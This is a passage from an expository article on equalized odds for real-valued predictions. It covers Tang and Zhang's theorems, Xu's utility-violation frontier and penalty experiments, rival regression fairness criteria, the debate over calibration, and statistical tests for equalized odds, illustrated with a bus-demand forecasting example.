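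Their Theorem 1 shows that every linear forecast αA + βX with β ≠ 0 violates equalized odds if at most one of the noise terms E_X and E is Gaussian. The theorem assumes that X influences the outcome, that A and Y are dependent, and that both noise terms have smooth densities that are positive everywhere.

To see why, imagine someone who knows a district's true demand and its forecast and tries to guess A. Each possible value of A implies a particular value of E_X and a particular value of E, and some of these are more plausible than others. The forecast gives nothing away about A only if, whenever it changes, the evidence from E_X and the evidence from E shift by exactly opposite amounts. In symbols, this means that

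k₁ × (log p_E)″(E) = k₂ × (log p_X)″(E_X),

where p_E and p_X are the densities of the two noise terms, the double prime marks a second derivative, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the weights. E can vary while E_X stays the same, and the reverse, so both sides have to be constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and the distribution with that log density is the Gaussian. With noise of any other shape, weights that balance the evidence in a quiet district fail in a busy one.

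If both terms are Gaussian, one ratio of α to β satisfies equalized odds, even if A is not Gaussian. For the districts, Tang and Zhang's formula gives the same 0.6 as before.

Theorem 1 leaves open whether a curved function might succeed where all linear ones fail. Theorem 2 covers any deterministic forecast f(A, X) of a continuous outcome. It assumes that A and Y are dependent, that every combination of their values can occur, that A does not fully determine Y, and that the features are related to Y. The forecast then meets equalized odds if and only if

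Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) p(x | a, y) dx

is the same for every group a, at every y and ŷ. The delta function δ picks out the feature values that f turns into the forecast ŷ. The integral adds up how common those values are among cases in group a with outcome y.

Q is the density of the forecast given the group and the outcome, so the theorem is the definition of equalized odds written in terms of f. It is still useful because it shows why equalized odds is hard to meet. The forecaster must choose f without knowing the outcome, yet the totals must agree at every outcome.

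With a single yes-or-no feature, one can check every deterministic rule. In one of Tang and Zhang's examples, the feature is present in 40% of negative cases and 60% of positive cases in one group, but in 70% of negative cases and 20% of positive cases in the other. Apart from giving a constant answer, a deterministic rule can only follow the feature or reverse it within each group, and no combination of these gives both groups the same true and false positive rates. If the figures in the first group had been 30% and 80%, following the feature there and reversing it in the other group would have made the rates match, but only by coincidence.

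With many features there is no such proof. The claim that deterministic forecasts generally fail rests on the reasonable but informal argument that coincidences of this kind are unlikely. A deterministic rule could also avoid this failure by using an irrelevant feature, such as the last digits of an account number, in place of a coin, though it would be just as arbitrary as a lottery.

### Real-valued predictions with a lottery

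A randomized forecast is drawn from a distribution that depends on the features and group. By Theorem 3, for continuous A, X and Y, some randomized forecast meets equalized odds and still depends on A and X. The theorem relies on the mild assumptions that Y depends on A, on X, and on X given A, and that the density of X given A and Y is finite.

As with the lender's four probabilities, the requirement that the groups match is linear in the probabilities, although there are now infinitely many of them. A purely random forecast always meets this requirement, and the aim of the proof is to find a solution that is not purely random.

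The theorem does not guarantee a useful forecast. A forecast that depends on the features can still be useless, for instance if it uses only a feature unrelated to demand. For yes-or-no predictions, Tang and Zhang have a stronger result. If the original model is informative in every group, the parallelograms overlap away from the diagonal, so some repaired prediction is also informative.

The published proof of Theorem 3 also has a gap. Its last step rescales the solution so that the probabilities for each combination of features and group add up to one. The scaling factor can differ between combinations, which could undo the match between groups, and the proof does not rule this out. Until someone closes this gap, the general guarantee for continuous data is better treated as a conjecture.

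The simulations give it some support. Tang and Zhang generated data from their linear model with non-Gaussian noise and trained neural networks to predict the outcome under a fairness penalty. Some networks also received a random number as an input, and these were about as accurate as the others. With uniform noise, a statistical test found no significant violation in 8 of 10 runs with the random input and 1 of 10 without it. With Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, the counts were 9 and 0.

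This raised the mean squared error of both kinds of network to 15 to 20 times that of an unconstrained model. In a related simulation with 200 training cases, the randomized forecasts did well only when the test set was not too large compared with the training set. A small violation probably remained, which a larger sample could detect.

Adding noise to an unfair forecast does not help unless the noise varies with the features and the group in the right way. On data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities, where the sensitive attribute was the share of Black residents, a random input improved the neural network's test results but not those of a linear model, which can only add the random number to its forecast. In the districts example, that would spread out the two distributions of forecasts but leave their averages 16 trips apart.

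Tang and Zhang also worried about lotteries. Under the two-cutoff rule, an applicant whose score lies between the cutoffs could keep asking the bank to rerun the model until the random draw favored them. If everyone did this, only the lower cutoff would matter, and the bank would in effect be using a deterministic rule that generally violates equalized odds. They noted that randomness is troubling when the stakes are high, and traced the problem to the criterion itself, which constrains outcomes for groups, not individuals.

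A bank could stop the repeated attempts by recording one draw per applicant. But two people in the same group with the same record would still get different answers, for no reason that either could contest. This objection is weaker for a bus operator who draws new forecasts every day, because luck evens out over a year of forecasts but not in a single loan decision.

### When the features are independent of the group given the outcome

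In the special case where the features X are independent of the group A given the outcome Y, every predictor that uses X alone meets equalized odds, with no need for a penalty, repair or randomization. For any given outcome, the features have the same distribution in every group, so anything computed from them does too.

The condition is plausible when the outcome produces the features and the group is related to them only through the outcome. Hardt and colleagues assumed this in a scenario where financial activity was related to race only through repayment. The condition is much less plausible when the features help produce the outcome, as weather and local events do with demand. In the districts example, the signal S is independent of the group but fails the condition because, among districts with 80 trips, it averages 12 in the low-demand group and −12 in the high-demand group.

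Theorem 1 covers linear forecasts, including X itself, so under its assumptions X can be independent of A given Y only if both noise terms are Gaussian and the coefficients balance exactly.

A guarantee that assumes this condition applies only to data in which ignoring the sensitive attribute is already enough. Most of the interest in equalized odds comes from other data, so such a guarantee is easy to overrate.

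### Conditional mutual information

If exact equality is out of reach or too expensive, a forecaster needs a way to say how far a prediction falls short. Conditional mutual information measures how much the prediction reveals about the sensitive attribute beyond what the outcome already reveals. For discrete variables it is

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_ŷ,a P(ŷ, a | y) log [ P(ŷ, a | y) / ( P(ŷ | y) P(a | y) ) ].

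For continuous variables, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums. Among cases with outcome y, the fraction compares how often a prediction and a group co-occur with how often they would if they were independent.

This quantity is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. If the criterion holds, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm is 0. For the converse, fix an outcome y and write p for the actual joint probabilities and q for the products in the denominator. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1,

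Σ p log(p/q) = −Σ p log(q/p) ≥ Σ p − Σ q ≥ 0,

where the sums run over the combinations that occur. The left side can be zero only if p = q throughout. The full expression averages these non-negative terms over the outcomes, so it is zero only if prediction and group are independent at every outcome that has positive probability. For continuous outcomes the same holds at almost every value.

The lender's original model has a conditional mutual information of about 0.04 bits (using base-2 logarithms), out of a possible 0.93. That looks tiny for a model under which defaulters in one group are four times as likely to get a loan as defaulters in the other, so the number needs to be interpreted before anyone uses it to set a standard.

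### The frontier between utility and violation

Xu combines this measure of violation with a measure of utility, the mutual information I(Ŷ; Y), which is how much information the prediction contains about the outcome. Each predictor then has a violation v and a utility u, and the frontier gives the highest utility available at each permitted level of violation. The frontier applies to continuous, discrete and mixed variables, as long as both quantities are finite.

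Allowing more violation can never lower the frontier, but with deterministic predictors it may be uneven, with jumps and dents. Xu proves that randomizing between predictors fills the dents and makes the frontier concave. Take two predictors at (v₁, u₁) and (v₂, u₂), and use the first with probability π. If the output also shows which predictor produced it, the mixture has

v = πv₁ + (1 − π)v₂ and u = πu₁ + (1 − π)u₂.

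This follows from the chain rule for information, because the coin is independent of the data and so carries no information about it by itself. Mixtures can therefore achieve every point on the straight line between any two points, and mixing at most two deterministic predictors is enough to reach any point on the frontier or come arbitrarily close to it. Because the frontier is concave, each further reduction in violation lowers utility by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

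This argument works only if the result of the coin flip is visible. A mixture with a visible coin flip has zero violation only if every predictor in it has zero violation. The lender's repair works because its output does not show the result of the lottery.

In the lender's example, the original model has a utility of 0.33 bits, and the repaired model has 0.17 bits with no violation. If the lender instead tosses a visible coin to choose between using the original model and refusing everybody, utility is slightly lower, at 0.16 bits, and a violation of 0.02 bits remains. Visible randomization based only on the old predictions and the group cannot reach zero violation at any positive utility. Xu's frontier is therefore the limit for visible randomization, and hidden randomization can sometimes beat it.

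Meeting equalized odds does not always reduce utility, since a perfect predictor of a discrete outcome has the highest possible utility and no violation. Xu proves that a trade-off is unavoidable under two conditions. The features must be independent of the sensitive attribute given the outcome, and no range of outcomes can occur in only some groups. The highest utility at zero violation then equals that of the best predictor that ignores the sensitive attribute, and any predictor with higher utility must violate equalized odds.

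The proof starts with a predictor that has zero violation and replaces each person's group with one fixed value. Under the two conditions, the distribution of predictions at each outcome stays the same, so the utility does too, which means that using the group does not improve it.

This is the special case in which predictors that ignore the group automatically satisfy equalized odds. The conclusion does not apply to the districts, where the forecast that ignores the group violates equalized odds and the repaired forecast uses the group. Xu mentions methods that can transform the features to satisfy the independence condition under suitable conditions, but the transformation then becomes the hard part of the problem. It remains an open question when a trade-off is unavoidable for arbitrary data.

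### Xu's penalty and experiments

To move along the frontier in practice, Xu adds an estimate of the conditional mutual information to the training loss as a penalty. In each batch, the method averages the model's predicted probabilities for every combination of true class and group, then measures how far each group's average lies from the average for the whole class. It also rescales the prediction loss and the penalty so that neither dominates training. The method doesn't need a second model that learns to detect the group, so it avoids adversarial training, which is often unstable.

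Xu compared the penalty with several established methods on five prediction tasks. The table shows results for four of the tasks when the gap between groups is at most one percentage point. The gap is the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates when the model draws each answer at random from its predicted probabilities. The ranking score is the chance that a positive case receives a higher predicted probability than a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best rival is the other method that did best on that measure.

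| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, Xu's penalty | Accuracy, best rival | Ranking, Xu's penalty | Ranking, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 68.0% | 72.5% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Reoffending, by race | 54.6% | 52.9% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Opening a bank deposit, by marital status | 83.0% | 88.1% | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Smiling in a photograph, by sex | 54.5% | 50.4% | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The penalty preserves the ranking of cases best on all four tasks but does not always give the best accuracy. The rival's 88.1% accuracy on bank deposits is about what you would get by predicting that no client opens a deposit, since only about one in ten did. All the figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Xu chose each method's best setting on the same test results the table reports.

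The loss from removing the last of the equalized-odds violation varies greatly between datasets. On the bank data, utility hardly falls until the violation is close to zero, then drops steeply. On the income and reoffending data, it declines gradually. For the photographs, accuracy with the penalty is 77.4% when a gap of five percentage points is allowed, 71.0% at two points and 54.5% at one. An organization that insists on exact equality may therefore lose far more utility or accuracy than one that tolerates a small gap.

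The results change when the model has to give a definite answer instead of drawing one at random. When the gap on the photographs is held to at most one point, accuracy with the penalty falls to 48.2%, compared with 64.3% for an adversarial method. Several methods looked fair on the photographs once a cutoff had turned probabilities into definite answers, but the probabilities still depended on sex. Using the probabilities directly, or moving the cutoff, would bring the difference back.

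The fifth task was to predict which of 20 occupations a person has, with nine racial groups as the sensitive attribute. The penalty needed no changes, whereas several rival methods could not be used without further work. When violation of equalized odds was kept low, the model trained with the penalty was right 8.7% of the time, compared with 5% for uniform guessing. An adversarial method did almost exactly as well, so the penalty's advantage here is mainly convenience.

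Xu's theorems cover continuous outcomes, but the penalty and all the experiments require a limited number of outcomes and groups. With real-valued demand, nearly every value occurs only once, so there is nothing to average. Xu lists a reliable estimator for continuous data as an open problem. A bus operator could sort demand into bands and use the penalty unchanged, but equalized odds for bands is a different requirement from equalized odds for exact demand.

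## Rival criteria for regression and where they disagree

Equalized odds requires whole distributions of predictions to match across groups at every level of the outcome, and real data rarely contain enough cases to check that. It is also hard to enforce computationally. For yes-or-no outcomes, Woodworth and colleagues proved, under an assumption from complexity theory, that finding a good linear predictor can take exponential time even if only the sign of its score must satisfy equalized odds. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria that compare only averages, errors or rankings. Some of these are weaker versions of equalized odds, while others measure something different, so a forecast can pass them and still violate equalized odds badly.

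### Averages and correlations

The simplest weakening keeps the conditioning on the outcome but compares only average predictions:

E[Ŷ | Y = y, A = 0] = E[Ŷ | Y = y, A = 1] for every y.

For a yes-or-no outcome these are the two balance conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues. Equalized odds implies equal averages for real-valued outcomes too.

A similar criterion requires the covariance between the prediction and the sensitive attribute to be zero at every outcome, written Cov(Ŷ, A | Y = y) = 0. With two groups coded 0 and 1, this covariance equals the difference between the groups' average predictions multiplied by both groups' shares at that outcome. Zero covariance is therefore the same as equal average predictions wherever both groups occur. The two conditions differ for an attribute such as age, because a forecast that is high for districts with young or old residents and low for those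 in between can have zero covariance with age but unequal averages across ages.

Equalized correlations, Woodworth and colleagues' covariance version of Darlington's formula, replaces all these conditions with a single equation:

Cov(Ŷ, A) × Var(Y) = Cov(Ŷ, Y) × Cov(Y, A).

It is attractive in practice because ordinary convex optimization can handle it for a linear model. However, del Barrio and colleagues note that outside the Gaussian case, even zero conditional covariance is generally weaker than equalized odds.

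Woodworth and colleagues write that equalized odds "generally" implies equalized correlations, but the implication can fail. Suppose Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the prediction Ŷ is Y², and a case belongs to group A = 1 exactly when Y = 0. The outcome fully determines the prediction, so equalized odds holds. But Cov(Y, A) is 0 while Cov(Ŷ, A) is −2/9, so equalized correlations fails. The implication does hold if the average prediction is a straight-line function of the outcome, as it is for the repaired forecast in the districts example.

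Conversely, equalized correlations does not guarantee equal averages, because gaps at different outcomes can cancel. For example, a forecast could favor one group among quiet districts and the other among busy ones.

Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, describes maximal correlation, the highest correlation that can be produced by transforming the prediction, the attribute or both. It is zero only when the two are independent, so equalized odds holds if it is zero at every outcome. For example, it can detect a difference in spread between groups, which appears as a correlation between group and the squared distance of the prediction from its average.

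### Pairs with similar outcomes

*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* avoids the need for exact matches by comparing every case in one group with every case in the other, giving more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. The weight d(yᵢ, yⱼ) is exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²) once the outcomes have been rescaled to have variance 1. Two of the resulting penalties are

f₁ = average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²,

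f₂ = [average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)]²,

where both averages run over all cross-group pairs. Berk and colleagues call f₁ individual fairness, because every difference adds to the penalty. They call f₂ group fairness, because a pair in which one group gets the higher prediction can offset a pair in which the other does. If the weight is the same for all pairs, f₂ no longer depends on the outcomes and simply compares the groups' overall average predictions.

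For yes-or-no outcomes, a hybrid penalty allows differences to cancel among positive cases and among negative cases, but not between positive and negative cases. It is zero exactly when the linear score has the same average in both groups for each outcome.

Neither f₁ nor f₂ tests equalized odds when outcomes are real numbers. The weights are positive for every pair, so f₁ can reach zero only if every prediction is the same. f₂ fails because it averages over pairs whose outcomes are similar but not necessarily equal. In the districts example, true demand in the weighted pairs is still 13.3 trips higher on average in the district from the high-demand group. The corresponding average difference in forecasts is 24 trips for the calibrated forecast, 13.3 for a perfect forecast and 10 for the repaired one, so minimizing f₂ would favor the repaired forecast over a perfect one. f₁ ranks the perfect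 forecast first, the repaired one second and the calibrated one last.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties are zero for a constant predictor but only small for a perfect one. A narrower weight, such as exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²/16) with demand measured in trips, would reduce the difference for a perfect forecast to about 0.4 trips. But few pairs would then have much weight, which would bring back the shortage of matching cases that the method was meant to avoid.

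### The size of the errors

Bounded group loss drops the comparison at each outcome and looks at how wrong the predictions are. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu define it as

E[ℓ(Y, Ŷ) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a,

where ℓ is a loss such as squared error and ζ is the highest average loss that any group may bear. They have in mind services such as speech or face recognition, where a mistake in either direction means a bad product.

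They prefer a cap to equal losses because equality can require making one group's predictions worse without helping anyone. Suppose the low-demand districts were easier to forecast, with an unavoidable squared error of 100, compared with 160 for the other group. To equalize losses, the operator would have to worsen the easier group's forecasts, which a cap of 160 would not require. If no model can get a group under the cap, the operator learns that it needs more data or better features for that group.

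Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, do compare losses directly, and they call the result equalized odds for regression. They measure the violation by

max over groups a and a′ of |g(a) − g(a′)|,

where g(a) is the model's performance in group a, for example its mean squared error. (Some work on demand forecasting compares percentage errors instead.) They cite the conditional independence that Hardt and colleagues defined, yet write that they know of no similar criterion for regression. In fact the 2016 definition already applies to regression, and Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, had written it out for real-valued scores.

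The shared name is misleading, because neither criterion implies the other. The calibrated forecast has a squared error of 160 in both groups but violates equalized odds. Subtracting 5 trips from every repaired forecast gives the reverse case. Equalized odds still holds, because shifting all the forecasts equally cannot make them depend on group. But the low-demand group's average error falls to zero while the other group's doubles to 10 trips, and the squared errors become 175 and 275. Equalized odds does imply equal loss among cases with the same outcome, but the overall losses can still differ because the groups have different mixes of outcomes.

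Sheng and colleagues also propose replacing the largest gap with a sparsity index, a measure of how unevenly a quantity is spread over a list. For K groups with losses w₁, …, w_K, their main version is

1 − (w₁ + … + w_K) / √(K × (w₁² + … + w_K²)).

The index is zero when all the losses are equal. Unlike the largest gap, it also takes account of groups whose losses fall between the highest and lowest. But adding the same amount to every group's loss lowers the index. Squared errors of 160 and 200 give an index of 0.006, while 1,160 and 1,200 give 0.0001, so a model that became far worse for everyone would appear fairer. Anyone who uses the index should report the losses next to it.

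*On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (2018) gives some support to error-based criteria. It considers a learner that receives cases one at a time and draws on several predictors, each fair on its own. If fairness means equalized odds, the learner cannot always stay fair while doing about as well as the best single predictor. If fairness means equal error rates, it can do both by running a separate weighting procedure for each group. The result covers general losses, not only yes-or-no mistakes. It shows that equal error is easier to maintain, but does not establish that it is the right criterion.

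The sign of the errors gives another criterion. Equal mean error requires

E[Ŷ − Y | A = 0] = E[Ŷ − Y | A = 1],

so that the model does not overestimate one group relative to the other. Berk and colleagues trace it to earlier work by Calders and colleagues on balanced residuals. Any calibrated forecast passes, since its mean error is zero in each group.

Base rate tracking, a close counterpart for risk scores in the philosophical literature, requires the difference between groups' average scores to equal the difference between their actual rates. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration but still incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Like McNamara's theorem, this result does not extend to unbounded forecasts such as m + (5/3)S, which meets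 both criteria.

### The ranking of pairs

Sometimes only the order of predictions matters, as when an operator has one spare bus and sends it to the district with the higher forecast. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, define the pairwise accuracy

A(i > j) = P(Ŷ > Ŷ′ | Y > Y′, first case in group i, second case in group j).

A(i > j) is the probability that the model ranks a case from group i above a case from group j, given that the case from group i truly has the higher outcome. Cross-group equal opportunity requires A(i > j) to be the same for every pair of different groups. Within-group equal accuracy requires A(i > i) to be the same for every group. Equalized odds has no separate version here, because ranking one case correctly above another also ranks the other correctly below it, so true positives and true negatives coincide.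 For a continuous attribute such as age, the criterion compares ranking accuracy on pairs in which the older person has the higher outcome with accuracy on pairs in which the younger person does.

Narasimhan and colleagues give a good reason to separate comparisons within groups from comparisons between them. If jazz lovers rate all the jazz and never give fewer than four stars, while stricter critics rate the classical music, the ratings are weak evidence of whether a given jazz record is better than a given symphony. Comparisons within each genre may still be reliable.

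A perfect forecast passes both tests, but one that satisfies equalized odds can still fail the cross-group test unless the groups have the same distribution of outcomes. In pairs with one district from each group, the busier district leads by an average of 44 trips when it is in the high-demand group but only 13 when it is in the low-demand group, which makes the order harder to predict. The repaired forecast orders 91% of pairs correctly when the high-demand district is busier and 69% when the low-demand district is.

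A linear forecast equalizes these rates only if its weight on the group average is about 0.42 times its weight on the features, whereas equalized odds requires 0.6 times. The forecast then ranks about 83% of pairs correctly in each direction. In this example, the ranking criterion therefore moves the forecast further from the groups' actual averages than equalized odds does.

### Three forecasts under the same criteria

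Comparing averages misses any violation that affects only the spread of the forecasts. Suppose the operator uses the repaired forecast, but unreliable passenger counters add random noise with a variance of 250 to the forecasts for the low-demand group. The average forecast at every level of true demand is still the same in both groups. But at a true demand of 80, the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 in the low-demand group and 12 in the other. If the operator cuts service wherever it forecasts fewer than 60 trips, 16% of the districts with a true demand of 80 lose service in the low-demand group, compared with 5% in the other.

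The table applies the criteria to this noisy forecast and the two earlier ones. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the low-demand group. For cross-group ranking, the first figure is the share of pairs ranked correctly when the district from the low-demand group is busier.

| Criterion | Calibrated forecast | Repaired forecast | Noisy repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Fails | Passes | Fails |
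| Equal averages at each outcome | Fails (16-trip gap) | Passes | Passes |
| Equalized correlations | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equal mean error | Passes (0, 0) | Fails (+5, −5) | Fails (+5, −5) |
| Equal squared error | Passes (160, 160) | Passes (200, 200) | Fails (450, 200) |
| Bounded group loss, cap of 180 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Within-group ranking | Passes (78%, 78%) | Passes (78%, 78%) | Fails (70%, 78%) |
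| Cross-group ranking | Fails (29%, 99%) | Fails (69%, 91%) | Fails (65%, 87%) |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sufficiency | Passes | Fails | Fails |

An auditor who used squared error and one who used average forecasts at each outcome would reach opposite verdicts on both the calibrated forecast and the noisy one. Each could accurately call their test a version of equalized odds for regression.

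Steinberg and colleagues warn that criteria based on averages can miss harmful differences in spread. To simulate such a case, they drew outcomes evenly between −10 and 10 and gave the two groups' predictions different amounts of random error. A classifier given both outcome and prediction could identify the group with a balanced accuracy of 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Checking squared error as well would catch the noisy forecast, but not every violation. Suppose the noise now has a variance of 250 in both groups. It is normally distributed in the high-demand group, but in the low-demand group, ten in eleven districts get a forecast 5 trips too high and the eleventh gets one 50 trips too low. The average forecast and the squared error are then the same in both groups at every level of true demand. Yet among districts with a true demand of 80, about 7% in the low-demand group have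 a forecast below 40, compared with 2% in the high-demand group.

### The same outcome or the same prediction

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from the choice of whom to compare. The case for equalized odds can be put as an argument about claims:

1. A district's actual demand determines its claim to service.
2. Districts with equal claims should get the same forecasts on average, and the same spread of forecasts, whatever their group.
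3. Therefore the forecast should be independent of group given demand.

Berk and colleagues accept something close to the first premise, since they treat the outcome as describing a case's "merit". Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the corresponding reason for wanting equal error rates, that people who behave the same way should on balance be treated the same way.

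The rival argument starts from what the decision maker can know:

1. When the operator assigns buses, it has the forecast and not the outcome.
2. A given forecast should be equally good evidence about demand in every group.
3. Therefore demand should be independent of group given the forecast.

The philosopher Hedden argues that calibration may be necessary for fairness and that none of the other statistical criteria he examines is. His argument uses a predictor that reports the exact bias of each person's coin as the chance of heads. No predictor could do better, and it is hard to see how this one is unfair to anyone.

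A predictor that scores each person by their coin's chance of landing heads can violate the balance conditions even when both groups get heads equally often. In an invented example, every coin in one room is fair, while in a second room half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. Each room gets heads half the time, but people who got heads have an average score of 0.5 in the first room and 0.82 in the second. Hedden accepts that such a difference can be a reason to suspect unfairness, but claims that it does not amount to unfairness.

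This is a strong objection to the first premise of the argument for equalized odds. If the unexplained part of demand is pure chance, a low-demand district with 80 trips typically had more than usual that day, and a high-demand district with 80 had fewer. Their equal outcomes are then a coincidence, and the calibrated forecast for each district was the one the evidence supported.

According to a reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument does not apply to most machine learning systems in use. One important difference between coins and districts is that the coin predictor has all the information there is about each person's chances, whereas a demand model uses only a few recorded features. Some of the model's seemingly random error may come from a lasting fact about a district that nobody recorded, such as low car ownership. A busy district in the low-demand group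 would then get a forecast that is too low every day, because the forecast is based on what is typical of its group.

The operator can tell which description fits by checking whether the same districts are under-forecast month after month. If they are not, Hedden's argument applies and there is little to repair. If they are, the complaint behind equalized odds is justified, but adding each district's past demand to the features is a better remedy because it corrects the forecasts that are wrong. The repaired forecast would instead be higher for many low-demand districts that were not persistently under-forecast.

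Calibration also has weaknesses as a standard of fairness. An operator could ignore the features and forecast 60 trips for every low-demand district and 100 for every other district. This forecast satisfies sufficiency, although it judges each district entirely by its group and has a squared error of 400. Hedden can answer that calibration is at most necessary for fairness, and that the operator should use the features because they improve the forecast. That answer is reasonable, but it means something besides calibration has to rule out the crude forecast.

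Ordinary training also often produces calibration within groups without any intervention, according to *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), which proves that the closer a learned score comes to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. Adopting calibration as the only criterion therefore comes close to accepting whatever an accurate model does, though someone who thinks accurate models are already fair will not see this as an objection.

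Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, disputes the claim that calibration is necessary. He argues that we do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different. A defender could reply that employers rarely state numerical predictions, so nobody can notice a lack of calibration.

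Another objection is that each district belongs to many groups. A forecast may be calibrated for low-demand and high-demand districts but not for coastal districts or districts with many students. This weakens the claim that a forecast of 80 means the same thing for every district. But it is not a reason to prefer equalized odds, which can also hold for one pair of groups and fail for others.

Del Barrio and colleagues suggest choosing the criterion according to how bias entered the data. If it distorted the features, as when most photographs of wolves have snow in the background, they recommend demographic parity. If past decisions distorted the recorded outcome, they recommend equalized odds. The second recommendation is hard to accept, since equalized odds would then compare people by the distorted outcome. Their model for this case also assumes that the features are independent of the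 attribute given that outcome, so no repair would be needed.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) introduces a criterion called spanning, which may offer a compromise between calibration and equalized odds. Unlike calibration, spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. It keeps some of calibration's useful properties, but it is weaker, so people who act on a forecast lose part of what calibration guarantees them.

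### The sign, the size or the distribution

People who agree on whom to compare can still disagree about what counts as harm. If forecasting too low means too few buses and forecasting too high means spare seats, the sign of the error matters most, but squared error does not show the sign. At a true demand of 80, the calibrated forecast has a squared error of 160 in both groups, but it is on average 8 trips too low in one group and 8 too high in the other.

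Signed errors can cancel when averaged. A group whose forecasts are 30 trips too low on half the days and 30 too high on the rest has a mean error of zero but poor bus service. This is a reason to compare the size of errors, particularly when both kinds of mistake hurt the people concerned. For example, when a speech recognizer mishears an accent, no direction of error helps the speaker. For a credit limit or a school grade, people usually care about the direction, and equal squared error would allow a model that consistently overrated one group and underrated the other.

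The argument for comparing whole distributions is that the forecaster often does not know how others will use the forecast. If buses are assigned in proportion to the forecast, the number a group gets depends only on its average forecast at each level of demand. If service depends instead on a single cutoff, only the share of forecasts below that cutoff matters. Equalized odds covers all such uses because it compares the whole distribution.

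This guarantee is worth the extra data when a forecast will feed many decisions, or decisions that nobody has yet designed. An operator with one known rule does not need it and can instead compare the buses the rule sends to each group, among districts with the same demand. That comparison takes far less data and measures the harm more directly.

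## Testing a real-valued predictor for equalized odds

An auditor sees only a sample of cases. Even a forecast that meets equalized odds exactly will show some difference between groups in a finite sample, so the auditor has to separate chance differences from real ones. A hypothesis test does this by starting from a null hypothesis, here that equalized odds holds:

H₀: Ŷ ⊥ A | Y.

The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least this unfavorable to the hypothesis if the hypothesis were true. By convention, auditors reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. A false alarm is the rejection of a forecast that meets the criterion. A test is valid at the 5% level if its false alarm rate is at most 5%. The test's power is the chance that it rejects a forecast that violates the criterion.

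For yes-or-no outcomes, a table of error rates is enough. The lender approved 90% of 800 repayers in one group and 78% of 500 in the other, a difference of about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With real-valued demand, hardly any two districts have the same outcome, so there are no error rates to compare.

### Sorting outcomes into bands

If the outcome has only a few possible values, the auditor can shuffle the group labels among cases with the same outcome and recompute the difference between groups after each shuffle. If equalized odds holds, the shuffled data are as likely as the real data, so a real difference that exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones is evidence of a violation. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as the local permutation test, which is valid for any measure of the difference.

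Trips are whole numbers, so an operator could in principle run this test on exact demand. But a demand level contributes to the test only if both groups have a district at that level, and with a few hundred districts, most levels would not meet this condition. The obvious remedy is to sort districts into demand bands and shuffle within each band.

However, cases in the same band still differ in their outcomes, which produces false alarms. In the band from 70 to 90 trips, the repaired forecast has the spurious gap of about 2.4 trips described earlier. Collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. A comparison of averages at the 5% level would reject the forecast about half the time with 225 cases per group in that band, and 98% of the time with 1,000 per group.

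Narrower bands reduce the spurious gap, which shrinks roughly with the square of the width. In a band 5 trips wide, the gap is only about 0.16 trips. But each band holds a quarter as many cases, so the test has less power to detect real violations. An auditor who uses bands should therefore narrow them as the data grow and check whether the result changes with the width.

### Regressing the forecast on the outcome and the group

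Another simple approach is to fit

Ŷ = β₀ + β₁Y + β₂A + error

and test whether β₂ is zero. For the calibrated district forecast, β₂ is 16 trips, so the regression finds the violation easily. For the noisy repaired forecast, which violates the criterion only in its spread, β₂ is zero, and the regression misses the violation however much data the operator collects.

The regression test can also reject a forecast that meets the criterion. This happens in the earlier example, where the prediction is Y² and group 1 contains exactly the cases with Y = 0. The regression gives β₂ = −1 because a straight line cannot follow Y² and the group label makes up for the poor fit.

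Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, considered a version that tests whether the slope on Y differs between groups. They rejected it because its false alarm rate is known to be correct only if the forecast is linear in the outcome. Testing the slopes alone would also miss the 16-trip gap in the calibrated forecast, which has a slope of 0.6 in both groups.

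### Why no test works for all data

Bands and straight lines are crude, and Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test of conditional independence works in general when the outcome is continuous. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most α for every continuous distribution that satisfies conditional independence, its chance of rejecting is also at most α for every one that violates it. At the 5% level, such a test would be no better than ignoring the data and rejecting one forecast in twenty at random.

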